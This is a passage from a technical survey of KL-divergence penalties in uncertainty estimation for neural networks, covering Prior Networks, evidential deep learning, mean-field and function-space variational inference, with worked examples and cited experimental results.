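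KL(model‖target) also changes how a prediction reverts to the prior. Where training and penalty inputs mix and the prior's share is s, the model's concentrations are the average of the two targets' concentrations, weighted by share, so a clearly labelled input gets 1 + 100(1 − s) for its class. At s = 0.5 the Dirichlet is (51, 1, 1), and its mean still gives that class 0.96, whereas a KL(prior‖model) penalty placed directly on the class probabilities would give 0.67. At s = 0.9 the Dirichlet mean is still 0.85. The loss of evidence appears mainly in the total concentration S, which falls from 103 at s = 0 to 53 and then 13, so a user who looks only at the class probabilities misses most of the warning.

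Malinin and Gales used this separation to defend against adversarial attacks. They trained on attacked images with a target such as (2, 1, 1), which is almost flat but still favours the correct class. An attacker then has to change the predicted class while preserving the sharpness of the Dirichlet. On a measure where 0.5 means the attacker succeeds completely, 1,000-step attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 0.25 against this defence and 0.5 against the others. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller.

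### Evidential deep learning

Prior Networks need a collection of unfamiliar inputs for training. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) proposed a method that uses only the ordinary training data. The network replaces the softmax with a function such as ReLU and outputs a non-negative number e_k for each class, called evidence. The concentrations are α_k = e_k + 1, so zero evidence gives the flat Dirichlet. The measure of uncertainty is K/S, now usually called vacuity, where K is the number of classes and S is the sum of the concentrations. It equals 1 when there is no evidence. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence for one of them, it equals 10/50, or 0.2.

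For an example with label y, where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is

Σ_k [ (y_k − m_k)² + m_k(1 − m_k)/(S + 1) ] + λ · KL(Dir(α̃)‖Dir(1, …, 1))

The sum over classes is the expected squared error when the class probabilities are drawn from the Dirichlet. Sensoy and colleagues preferred it to two versions based on the log loss, which tended to produce excessive evidence. In the KL term, α̃ equals α except that the correct class's concentration is reset to 1. This removes the evidence for the correct class, so the term penalizes only evidence for the wrong ones. If the first of three classes is correct, the KL term is zero for a prediction of (30, 1, 1) and 2.29 nats for both (30, 10, 1) and (300, 10, 1).

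The weight λ grows during training as min(1, t/10), where t is the current epoch (pass through the training data). If the penalty started at full strength, it could push the predictions for misclassified examples to the flat Dirichlet before the network had a chance to learn to classify them correctly.

When labels are ambiguous, this KL term works against the purpose of a Dirichlet output. If three classes are equally likely at an input, the right output is something like (10, 10, 10). Whichever label an example has, the other two concentrations count as wrong evidence, and the penalty is 2.20. The sharper Dirichlet lowers the expected squared error by only 0.145, from 0.833 for the flat one to 0.688. The flat Dirichlet therefore has the lower loss for any λ above 0.066, even though the input is familiar. With ten equally likely classes, the same comparison gives a threshold of about 0.01.

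In their paper on the Python library *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) increase λ to 1.0 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and to 0.01 over 5 epochs on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 value is about a hundred times the ten-class threshold. This may do little harm on CIFAR-10, where few images are ambiguous, but the same value would be a poor choice for data with noisy labels.

The second weakness is that the loss contains no term for unfamiliar inputs. Evidential deep learning relies on the network producing little evidence when an input contains none of the patterns it learned. Kang and colleagues' finding that features shrink on many unfamiliar images partly supports this. But the theorem of Hein and colleagues suggests the opposite for inputs whose values can grow. If any output of a ReLU network eventually slopes upwards along a ray from the origin, the evidence grows without limit and the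 vacuity tends to zero, even as the input moves farther from the data.

In the original experiments, Sensoy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, then trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five. Its predictions on the unfamiliar images had entropies closer to the maximum than those of ensembles and several Bayesian networks. Accuracy on the five familiar classes was 83%, compared with 84% for the best competitors. The entropy plots covered only unfamiliar images, so a network that was uncertain about every image would also have done well on them.

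### The objection to learning epistemic uncertainty from labels

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that no such training can be expected to measure faithfully what a network does not know. The argument starts with why ordinary probabilistic training works. Every input has a true distribution of labels, and the labels in the data are samples from it, so minimizing a loss such as NLL rewards the network for predicting that distribution.

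The true class probabilities at an input are fixed numbers, so nobody can estimate a Dirichlet from a sample of them. The Dirichlet describes the learner's belief, which depends on its assumptions and prior knowledge as well as on the data. A loss for training Dirichlets still has to compare them with labels, and the common way, used by Sensoy and colleagues, is to average an ordinary loss over the Dirichlet.

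For a convex loss such as NLL or squared error, the average loss over a distribution is at least as high as the loss at its mean. Spreading out the Dirichlet therefore never lowers the loss, and without a penalty the best Dirichlet is a spike of infinite concentration. Bengs and colleagues illustrate this with a coin, where the best Dirichlet after any number of tosses is a spike at the observed share of heads. One head in two tosses gives the same complete certainty as a million heads in two million.

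A KL penalty towards the flat Dirichlet stops the concentrations from growing without limit, but it does not by itself make them depend on the amount of data. If the loss for each coin toss is the expected NLL plus λ · KL(model‖flat) for the whole Dirichlet, the best concentration for heads is 1 + f/λ, where f is the share of heads. With λ = 0.1 and half the tosses heads, the best concentrations are (6, 6) after two tosses and after two million. Bayesian updating from the flat Dirichlet gives (2, 2) after two tosses and just over a million for each side after two million. Adding the KL term once for the whole dataset, with λ = 1, would reproduce the Bayesian result.

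The Prior Network loss with KL(model‖target) has the same form on training data. When the sharp target has a concentration of 101 for the correct class, the loss equals 100 times the sum of the expected NLL and a KL(model‖flat) penalty with λ = 1/100. This is why S was 103 for three classes regardless of the labels. In evidential deep learning, the KL term excludes evidence for the correct class, so nothing limits the evidence at an input that always has the same label.

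Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared trained Dirichlets with a reference distribution that they define as the target, in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) summarize that paper's three main theorems in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* One loss, common in evidential regression, has no unique best second-order distribution. The loss more common in classification gives a spike when the penalty weight λ is 0. With a penalty, there is always some λ above zero for which the best distribution differs from the reference. This last theorem does not rule out a λ that works, but a designer who has only labels does not know the reference distribution and so cannot check which λ that would be.

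Evidential methods can still be defended as a source of useful heuristic scores, without the Bayesian interpretation. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, credit Shen and colleagues with showing that evidential networks can detect unfamiliar inputs well even though their uncertainty should not be interpreted as Bayesian. To reject unfamiliar inputs, a user needs only a score that is higher for them than for familiar ones. The Prior Network concentrations can provide this, since S falls where penalty inputs outnumber training inputs. The concentrations measure relative density, so doubling both datasets would leave them unchanged.

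The heuristic then has to be tested by experiment, and the results depend on the benchmark. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues found that evidential networks were worse than a single ordinary network at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and were among the worst methods at detecting images very different from the training data. Hüllermeier co-wrote both critiques and this benchmark, so the comparison is not fully independent, but it uses a larger dataset and network than the original experiments. The reply is convincing for methods that train on suitable unfamiliar data and much less so for evidential deep learning at this scale.

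### Evidential training with and without the KL term

Two recent papers varied the KL term. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with several values of λ, the weight on the KL term. At λ = 0, nearly all test predictions had low vacuity, including wrong ones. When an adversarial attack altered the images, accuracy fell but vacuity stayed low. Larger weights made vacuity rise with the strength of the attack but lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

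At λ = 1, accuracy on CIFAR-100 collapsed to 34.3% because the network gave nearly uniform predictions for many images. Its ECE was only 1.6% because its low confidence matched its low accuracy, as with the constant "cat" classifier. Pandey and colleagues warn against reading the low ECE as success.

They trace the collapse to a region where learning stops. The gradient reaching each output is multiplied by the slope of the function that turns outputs into evidence. For ReLU this slope is exactly zero once the output is negative, and for the smooth alternatives it tends to zero as the evidence does. An example with no evidence for any class therefore has no effect on the weights, even if its label is known. The KL term pushes examples towards this region and cannot bring them back. The problem can also occur without this term. An evidential network with ReLU and no KL term, given only four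 digits to learn, got stuck with two of them at zero evidence, while an ordinary classifier learned all four.

A model should output zero evidence for unfamiliar inputs, so the difficulty is keeping it from doing the same for training examples. Pandey and colleagues add a term that raises the output for the correct class when that output is negative, with a strength equal to the vacuity. At λ = 1 this restored accuracy to about 70%, but the ECE was 26.4% because the predictions were far too cautious. The evidence function also affected accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was 55.5% with ReLU and 75.8% with an exponential. The new term raised the exponential's accuracy only to 76.0%.

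Hayta and colleagues ran matched comparisons on recordings of 30 spoken words, with five runs per method. The model withholds its most uncertain predictions until 99.9% of the rest are correct. The score is the share of all recordings that it both answers and gets right:

| Training | Ranked by vacuity (%) | Ranked by entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, no KL term | 47.1 | 75.6 |
| Evidential, with KL term | 81.6 | 81.6 |
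| Ordinary softmax | 62.0 | 88.4 |
| Softmax with KL term | 80.4 | 84.5 |

The KL term made vacuity a much better guide to errors, and the gain was larger than the variation between runs. Its effect on entropy was small compared with that variation. Accuracy with no predictions withheld hardly changed, at 96.9% with the term and 96.7% without it in the evidential network. All the recordings came from the same source as the training data, so the test does not measure the term's effect on unfamiliar inputs. Hayta and colleagues also cite two papers, one by Shen and colleagues, arguing that leaving out the KL term improves detection of such inputs.

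The two scores of 81.6% in the second row are probably equal because the penalty has removed nearly all evidence for wrong classes, leaving concentrations close to (1 + e, 1, …, 1). Vacuity and entropy then both depend only on e and rank the predictions in the same order. Vacuity therefore adds nothing to the class probabilities, and the network can no longer output (10, 10, 10) for an ambiguous input. An ordinary softmax classifier, with its predictions ranked by entropy, had the best result in the table.

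## The KL term over weights in variational inference

Penalties on predictions, whether on class probabilities or on Dirichlet concentrations, require the designer to choose the inputs at which to apply them. Variational inference trains a Bayesian neural network by maximising the ELBO, whose KL term compares the approximate posterior q(θ) with a prior p(θ) over the weights. This term involves no inputs, so the designer does not have to make that choice. Any reduction in confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to come from how uncertainty about the weights affects the outputs.

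### From uncertain weights to wide predictions

Suppose a model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has a standard normal prior on each weight, all 100 training inputs lie at (1, 1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The data reduce the standard deviation of the sum w₁ + w₂ to about 0.10 but contain no information about the difference w₁ − w₂, which keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41. The prediction at (1, 1) depends only on the sum, so its uncertainty is small. The prediction at (1, −1) depends only on the difference, so it stays as uncertain as it was before training, even though nobody chose (1, −1) as a penalty input.

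If a ReLU unit in a neural network is off at every training input, the data cannot constrain the weight that connects it to the output. Once an input moves far enough to switch the unit on, that weight's prior spread adds uncertainty to the prediction, and this uncertainty grows with distance.

In the two-weight model, the data leave a combination of weights at its prior, not a single weight. The exact posterior can represent this because it includes the correlation between w₁ and w₂. The most common approximation, the mean-field approximation, treats every weight as independent and so loses the correlation. The closest independent Gaussians give each weight a standard deviation of 0.10, with these results for the function value:

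| Input | Exact posterior, standard deviation | Mean-field, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), where the data are | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (1, −1), where there are none | 1.41 | 0.14 |

Mean-field inference overestimates uncertainty at the data and underestimates it by a factor of ten away from them. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) proves a general version of the first error for Bayesian linear regression, showing that the approximation underestimates variance on average but overestimates it along the main direction of the training data.

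### What it costs to move a weight

Let the prior on each weight be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and let the approximate posterior for weight i have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. Because both distributions treat the weights as independent, the KL divergence is a sum with one term per weight:

KL(q(θ)‖p(θ)) = ½ Σᵢ [ μᵢ²/s² + σᵢ²/s² − 1 − ln(σᵢ²/s²) ]

A weight whose posterior equals its prior adds nothing to the KL term. With s = 1, a weight with posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 2.31 nats. A weight with the same standard deviation but mean 0 still adds 1.81 nats.

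The total KL penalty can grow with the number of weights, while the amount of data limits how much a better fit can raise the log-likelihood. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so going from uniform guesses to perfect predictions raises the log-likelihood by 50,000 × ln 10, or about 115,000 nats. At an average of one nat per weight, the KL penalty for a small image network with 272,000 weights would be more than twice that gain.

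The sum can also differ between weights that give the same predictions. The function w₁·ReLU(w₂x) is the same for the weights (1, 1) and (0.1, 10), but the squared means contribute 1 nat in the first case and about 50 in the second. Since the weights determine the outputs, the KL divergence between the output distributions under q and under the prior can never exceed KL(q(θ)‖p(θ)). A small KL over weights therefore keeps the output distribution close to the prior's at every input, including the training inputs, but a large one does not guarantee that the two distributions differ.

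### The output prior that a weight prior implies

The effect of a standard normal prior over the weights on the network's output depends on the size of the network. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the example of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units. Under this prior, its output at the origin has a standard deviation of about 1,000, whereas practitioners usually rescale the training outputs to a standard deviation of 1. The variance is this large because each layer sums 50 random contributions, which with ReLU units multiplies the variance by about 25.

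The outputs can also become almost certain while the weights stay just as uncertain. Some theoretical work defines the output as the average of M hidden units instead of their sum. As Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) explain in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, the prior over functions then shrinks to a single fixed function as M grows. If each unit contributes a standard deviation of 1, the average of 10,000 units has a standard deviation of 0.01.

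The usual compromise divides the sum by √M, which keeps the output variance the same at every network width. In the limit of infinite width, the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process. The prior variance of the output still depends on the input. For a linear network without biases and with d inputs, the prior variance at x is ‖x‖²/d, so it is zero at the origin and grows with the square of the distance from it. A designer who wants predictions to revert to a particular spread has to work out what the weight prior implies at the inputs that matter.

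### Too little uncertainty in the gap

On the noisy sine wave, the posterior should have little uncertainty about the curve within each of the two bands and more uncertainty between them. Foong and colleagues use a network with two ReLU units and two data points to explain why a posterior with independent weights struggles to do this. Functions drawn from the exact posterior all pass close to both points but bend at different places in between. Moving a bend without losing the fit requires changing several weights together. If the weights vary independently, any randomness large enough to create spread in the gap also disturbs the predictions at the data points.

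*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* turns this into a theorem about networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian weights. Let r be a point on the line segment between p and q. If the segment passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than both ends are, then

Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)]

The same bound holds if the segment crosses at a right angle a plane where one input coordinate is zero, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. So if the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it cannot exceed about 0.14 at r, however far apart p and q are.

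The proof splits the variance into two parts. The first is the output variance for fixed incoming weights, which is a sum over hidden units of each output weight's variance times the unit's squared activation. Each squared activation is a convex function of the input, flat and then curving upwards, so the sum cannot rise to a peak between two low points. Correlations between output weights would add negative terms that allow a peak, but the mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent. The second part, the variance that comes from the incoming weights, is not convex, but it satisfies a weaker restriction that is enough for the bound.

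Because the theorem concerns the family of distributions, it holds for any prior, optimiser or penalty weight λ. Its geometric conditions limit its scope, since a gap that lies entirely on one side of the origin may not meet them. However, practitioners usually centre their inputs, which puts the origin in the middle of the data, and the same paper reports similar behaviour on lines between random points.

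The model itself does not seem to cause the overconfidence. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a slow sampling method that can come very close to the exact posterior. For a network with 50 hidden units and two clusters of data, HMC gave almost the same predictions as the corresponding Gaussian process, with uncertainty that grew between the clusters. Mean-field inference was as confident between the clusters as it was at them.

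Depth removes the restriction in principle, because a mean-field network with two hidden layers and enough units can match any continuous mean and variance function on a bounded region. But after training, mean-field networks of several depths often had a standard deviation about ten times too small between the clusters, and it was somewhat too large at the clusters. Even when training started from weights that gave the right uncertainty between the clusters, maximising the ELBO removed it. This suggests that the objective is at least part of the problem.

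The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic. It stresses the theorem's caveats and presents a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units that is visibly more uncertain between two groups of data. This single example shows that training can find such a solution, but doesn't show that it usually does.

The failure has practical consequences for active learning. On the "naval" dataset, where a held-out middle third had already caused ordinary networks to fail badly, each model started with five labelled points and added 50 one at a time. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data, where always predicting the average would score about 1:

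| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen points | Gaussian process, random points | Mean-field, chosen points | Mean-field, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The Gaussian processes here are the infinitely wide versions of the same networks. They improved by a factor of three or more when they chose their points, while the mean-field networks did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. The one-layer mean-field network never chose a point from the clusters nearest the origin, as the theorem would suggest.

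### Overpruning

The KL term can also effectively remove hidden units from a network. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a mean-field network with 50 hidden units on the Boston housing data. In 39 of the units, the posterior over the output weight was concentrated near zero and the posteriors over the incoming weights had returned to the prior, so only the other 11 units affected the prediction.

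Switching off a unit can reduce the KL term because the term sums over weights. Suppose a useful unit needs a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of its 13 incoming weights, under a standard normal prior. These weights contribute at least 13 × 1.81, or 23.5 nats. Fixing the unit's single output weight at zero with the same precision contributes 1.81 nats, and the incoming weights, which then no longer affect the fit, can return to their prior, where their KL is zero.

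The incoming weights of those 39 units are as uncertain as the prior allows, but none of that uncertainty reaches the output because the posterior over each unit's output weight is concentrated at zero. With little data, most output weights should be uncertain. Trippe and Turner also found that the training NLL fell at first and then rose as pruning set in, a sign of underfitting.

Poor optimisation does not seem to be the cause of the pruning. In a second experiment, the data came from a network of the same form, and training started at the true weights with little uncertainty. Many units were still pruned, and the sampled functions turned into a few steps, one for each remaining unit. Pruning decreased as the number of data points rose from 5 to 100.

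It was less clear that pruning hurt test scores. Trippe and Turner compared mean-field inference with a simpler method that gives every weight the same fixed variance and so cannot prune. Across six regression datasets, the simpler method was clearly better only on the yacht data, where its average log-likelihood was −0.70, against −1.00 for mean-field inference. The two methods were close on the other five. In image classification, pruning can leave accuracy nearly unchanged. Trippe and Turner cite a mean-field network for handwritten digits that lost 98% of its weights while its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%.

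### Wide networks that ignore the data

Overpruning removes some of the units, but in very wide networks the whole prediction can return to the prior, including at the training inputs. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* for networks of any depth with width M, outputs scaled by 1/√M, and Gaussian noise of fixed size. The activation function must have a bounded slope and be odd, meaning φ(−z) = −φ(z). Examples are tanh and the sigmoid minus a constant. For any fixed dataset, the best mean-field approximation then converges to the prior as M grows, whereas the exact posterior converges to the Gaussian process posterior, which fits the data.

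For one hidden layer, the argument runs as follows:

1. The prior is itself a mean-field distribution. Its KL term is zero, so its ELBO is just its expected log-likelihood, which approaches a fixed value as M grows.
2. The best approximation q* has an ELBO at least as high. Its expected log-likelihood has a ceiling, because a Gaussian density with fixed noise has a maximum. KL(q*‖p) therefore cannot exceed the difference between this ceiling and the prior's expected log-likelihood. This limit does not grow with M.
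3. The KL term includes half the sum of the squared means. The means of all the weights together can therefore move only a limited distance from zero, even if there are millions of them.
4. Since the weights are independent, the mean output is 1/√M times the product of the mean output weights and the mean activations, summed over the units. With an odd activation, a unit whose incoming weights have mean zero also has a mean activation of zero. The size of each factor is therefore at most proportional to √KL, and the mean output can move only in proportion to KL/√M.
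5. A similar bound holds for the variance. Once both the mean and the variance are back at their prior values, the fit no longer earns anything that could pay for a KL above zero, so the KL itself tends to zero.

For one hidden layer, Coker and colleagues sharpen the bound in step 4 to

|mean under q − mean under prior| ≤ (2/3) · √((1 + ‖x‖²/D) / M) · KL(q‖p)

where D is the number of inputs. With a KL of 20 nats and ‖x‖²/D = 1, the mean can move by at most 0.19 at M = 10,000 and 0.019 at M = 1,000,000. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the second figure means that the network has learned almost nothing.

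A Gaussian process does not have this problem because its posterior can combine tiny, coordinated changes in many weights. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2021) adds that a model with fixed random incoming weights can also gain units without this penalty. The problem arises when the KL term penalizes changes to the incoming weights of every new unit.

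The bounds are too loose to give useful numbers at common widths, and they weaken with depth. The limit on the KL also grows in proportion to the number of observations N, so the one-layer argument needs M to be much larger than N². In practice, the collapse happens at smaller widths than the bounds guarantee. With two observations at −1 and +1, trained networks wider than about 1,000 units had a mean within roughly 0.01 of the prior's.

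Zhang and Randrianarisoa give an exact threshold for a simpler case, a linear network with one hidden layer and standardised, uncorrelated inputs. At the best mean-field solution, at most one hidden unit has weights with nonzero means. Even that unit drops out once

M > (N/σ²)² · ‖R‖² / d

where σ² is the noise variance, d is the number of inputs and R is the vector of least-squares slopes. With 100 observations, a noise variance of 1, two inputs and slopes of total length 1, the threshold is 5,000 units. Beyond it, the mean prediction is zero everywhere. The exact posterior of an infinitely wide network would keep 98% of the least-squares slope from the same data.

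Coker and colleagues prove that for ReLU, which is not odd, some datasets keep the mean prediction away from the prior at any width. The average activation of a ReLU unit is positive and depends on the input even when all its incoming weights stay at the prior. Moving each of the M output weights by 1/√M therefore shifts the prediction by an amount that does not depend on the width, and adds only half a nat to the KL term. The shift improves the fit only if the data resemble the shape of the average activation. On the two-observation dataset, a very wide ReLU network still looked much like its prior, and on the other datasets tested, wider ReLU networks tended to fit worse.

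*Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) does prove a collapse for ReLU networks, both for classification with cross-entropy and for squared error. It defines the output as an average over M units, so the same low-KL shift in the output weights changes the output by only about 1/√M. The collapse is more dangerous under this scaling because the prior over functions is almost a single function at large widths. A network that reverts to this prior ignores the data and is also certain of its predictions.

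Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, saw the difference between activations at widths used in practice. They fitted networks with one hidden layer to 500 noisy points from a one-dimensional curve. With 1,000 or 2,000 sigmoid units, the mean-field prediction returned to the prior, but with ReLU it followed the data. When they trained networks with 200 ReLU units on the middle of the input range and tested them on both ends, neither mean-field inference nor HMC became more uncertain outside the training region. In wide networks, the HMC intervals in this test became so narrow that they almost never contained the true values. HMC is often the reference for exact inference, but Sheinkman and Wade suspect it did not explore the posterior fully, so the result may not reflect the exact posterior.

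### Separate variances for constrained and free directions

In the two-weight model, a good approximation needs a small variance along the direction (1, 1) and the prior variance along (1, −1). *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a variational method for large networks. It divides the weight space around the current mean weights into two sets of directions. Small steps in the first set, called the kernel, leave the loss on every training example unchanged, while steps in the remaining directions, called the image, change it. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with one standard deviation for each set, σ_ker and σ_im. Its covariance links all the weights but has only two adjustable numbers.

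Training ties the prior's standard deviation to σ_ker. The closed-form KL then simplifies. If D is the number of weights, R the dimension of the kernel, θ̂ the mean weights and r = σ_im²/σ_ker²,

KL(q(θ)‖p(θ)) = ½ [ (D − R)(r − 1 − ln r) + ‖θ̂‖²/σ_ker² ]

The posterior keeps the prior's variance in the kernel directions, so only the mean adds to the KL term there. The other D − R directions add a penalty for being narrower than the prior, and there are at most as many of these as training examples. For 50,000 images and the network of 272,000 weights, that is less than a fifth of all directions. The drawback of this tie is that training adjusts the prior's width, so the spread of predictions away from the data does not express a designer's judgement about plausible outputs.

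The main difficulty is finding the kernel, because the matrix that describes it has D² entries. Fadel and colleagues avoid building that matrix by drawing a random vector and numerically removing the part that would change the loss on the current batch. The remainder is a step in the kernel, and the removed part is a step in the image. The kernel and image directions shift whenever the mean weights change, so each update combines part of the previous step with new noise. Each removal takes about ten extra backward passes.

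One regression test compared VIKING with IVON, a recent mean-field method, on ten points from a sine curve with a gap in the middle. IVON's samples fitted the points but showed little uncertainty, while VIKING's spread out near the edges of the data and beyond. This evidence is a plot of one small example.

The image experiments measured NLL on test images from the same source as the training images, averaged over three runs:

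| Training images | Ordinary network | IVON | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.410 | 0.335 | 0.332 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.177 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.536 | 0.817 | 0.407 |

VIKING improved on the ordinary network every time and on IVON by a wide margin on the two harder datasets, but it was not the best method overall. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for VIKING, and a Bayesian treatment of the last layer alone matched VIKING's NLL.

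Fadel and colleagues also report large improvements in ECE, but their figures cannot be the standard ECE. For the ordinary MNIST network, they give an accuracy of 0.986, an average confidence of 0.996 and an ECE of 0.247. The standard formula cannot give more than 0.018 when accuracy and confidence are this close to 1, so the NLL is the better guide.

Unfamiliar images appeared only in detection tests, which scored each image by the variance of its class probabilities across sampled networks. VIKING's AUROC was 0.972 for a network trained on digits and tested against clothing images, compared with 0.928 for the ordinary network. With training on clothing and testing against handwritten letters, VIKING reached 0.830 and the ordinary network 0.659, but an earlier method that finds the kernel after ordinary training reached 0.928. The gain was small between CIFAR-10 and the similar images of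 CIFAR-100, from 0.778 to 0.805.

Fadel and colleagues did not test calibration under distribution shift, for example on corrupted images that keep their labels. In their image experiments, the KL term tended to dominate training, so they multiplied it by a λ between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, which left it with little influence.

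## The KL term over functions in variational inference

A prior on a network's weights controls its outputs only indirectly. Function-space variational inference instead puts the prior p(f) directly on the functions that the network might compute. Training then compares the network's own distribution over functions, q(f), with this prior:

functional ELBO = Σₙ E_q[ ln p(yₙ | f(xₙ)) ] − KL(q(f)‖p(f))

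The KL term over functions is a penalty on outputs that follows from the ELBO, so nobody has to add it by hand. If the prior is a Gaussian process, a designer can choose its mean and variance in the units of the output. The noise-based penalty of Hafner and colleagues, in its Bayesian form, was an early version of this idea.

A KL over functions is also the same for two sets of weights that compute the same function, while their KLs over weights can be very different.

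### From functions to finite sets of inputs

A function has a value at every input, so q(f) and p(f) are distributions over infinitely many numbers and have no ordinary density. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* how to reduce the KL between them to ordinary ones. Let X be a finite set of inputs and f_X the list of function values at those inputs. Then

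KL(q(f)‖p(f)) = sup_X KL(q(f_X)‖p(f_X))

The supremum is the smallest number that the KL on the right does not exceed for any finite set of inputs X. Adding an input to X never lowers the KL, because an extra function value cannot make two distributions harder to tell apart.

The two-weight model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with 100 observations at (1, 1), shows how the result depends on X. The table gives the KL in nats from a standard normal prior, ignoring any shift in the mean:

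| Inputs in X | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), where the data are | 2.15 | 1.81 |
| (1, −1), where there are none | 0 | 1.81 |
| Both | 2.15 | 3.63 |

Adding a third input would not change the KL values, because the function values at these two inputs determine both weights. The last row therefore gives the suprema. At (1, −1), the exact posterior still equals the prior, so its KL is zero. The mean-field approximation has a KL of 1.81 there because it expresses a certainty that the data do not support.

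The function-space KL reflects this error but cannot correct it while the approximation keeps the weights independent. The variance limit on mean-field ReLU networks with one hidden layer still applies for the same reason.

### Training with context points

Nobody can search every finite set of inputs during training. Sun and colleagues therefore restrict the sets to a fixed size. They call the inputs in them measurement points, and later papers call them context points. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, describe a common practical version, which replaces the supremum with an average over randomly drawn sets X_c:

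objective = Σₙ E_q[ ln p(yₙ | f(xₙ)) ] − λ · E[ KL(q(f_{X_c})‖p(f_{X_c})) ]

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary ELBO. A context set might combine some training inputs with points drawn uniformly from a region around them.

This penalty compares the joint distribution of several function values. Suppose the prior gives two nearby inputs a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.99. If the model matches the prior's mean and variance at both inputs but treats the two values as independent, a penalty computed separately at each input is zero. The joint KL(model‖prior) is 47 nats, because the prior makes functions that change sharply between the two inputs very unlikely. A designer can therefore use the penalty to specify how smooth the functions should be as well as how uncertain the predictions should be.

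With λ = 1, the objective is a valid lower bound on the log probability of the training data if every context set contains all the training inputs, which is infeasible for large datasets. *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) adds a fixed number of extra points to each training batch and notes that the resulting objective bounds only the log probability of that batch. The paper also argues that reliable uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs reduces to choosing a meaningful prior over functions. That would hold for the full supremum, but with sampled context sets, the location of the context points also matters, as it does for any other penalty input.

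### Why the divergence can be infinite

Burt and colleagues raised the more basic objection that the KL between a neural network's distribution over functions, q, and a Gaussian process prior, p, is usually infinite. A model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, shows why. Its values at x = 1 and x = 2 always satisfy f(2) = 2·f(1), so every pair of values lies on one line in the plane. A Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives that line a probability of zero. The KL averages ln(q/p) over q, and q puts all its probability on a line to which p gives none, so the KL is infinite.

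The same happens with larger networks. If a network has D weights, its values at more than D inputs lie on a surface with at most D dimensions, and the Gaussian process gives that surface zero probability. The exception is a degenerate Gaussian process, whose functions are combinations of a finite number of fixed functions.

The computed KL is rarely infinite during training, because a network usually has far more weights than a batch has context points. In practice, however, it does not converge as the number of points grows. For example, if q and the prior are Gaussian processes with the same correlations but q has twice the variance, the KL is 0.153 nats per context point, which makes 1.5 nats for 10 points and 153 for 1,000. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the number of context points as well as on λ. Burt and colleagues conclude that the KL to a Gaussian process prior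 is not a useful objective.

### Two ways to keep it finite

*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same network architecture for the prior and the posterior. The KL over functions therefore cannot exceed the KL over weights, which is finite for ordinary Gaussian distributions.

The KL at the context points still has no exact formula, because a network is not linear in its weights. Rudner and colleagues approximate it by a straight-line expansion around the mean weights m:

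f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; m) + J(x)·(θ − m)

J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the function values at the context points are approximately Gaussian with covariance JΣJᵀ, and the KL between two Gaussians has a closed form. The approximation is most accurate when the weights have small variances. For example, take w₁·ReLU(w₂x) at x = 2, where both weights have mean 1. When each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the approximation gives an output standard deviation of 0.283, and the exact value is 0.284. When each weight has a standard deviation of 1, the approximation gives 2.83, and the exact value is 3.27.

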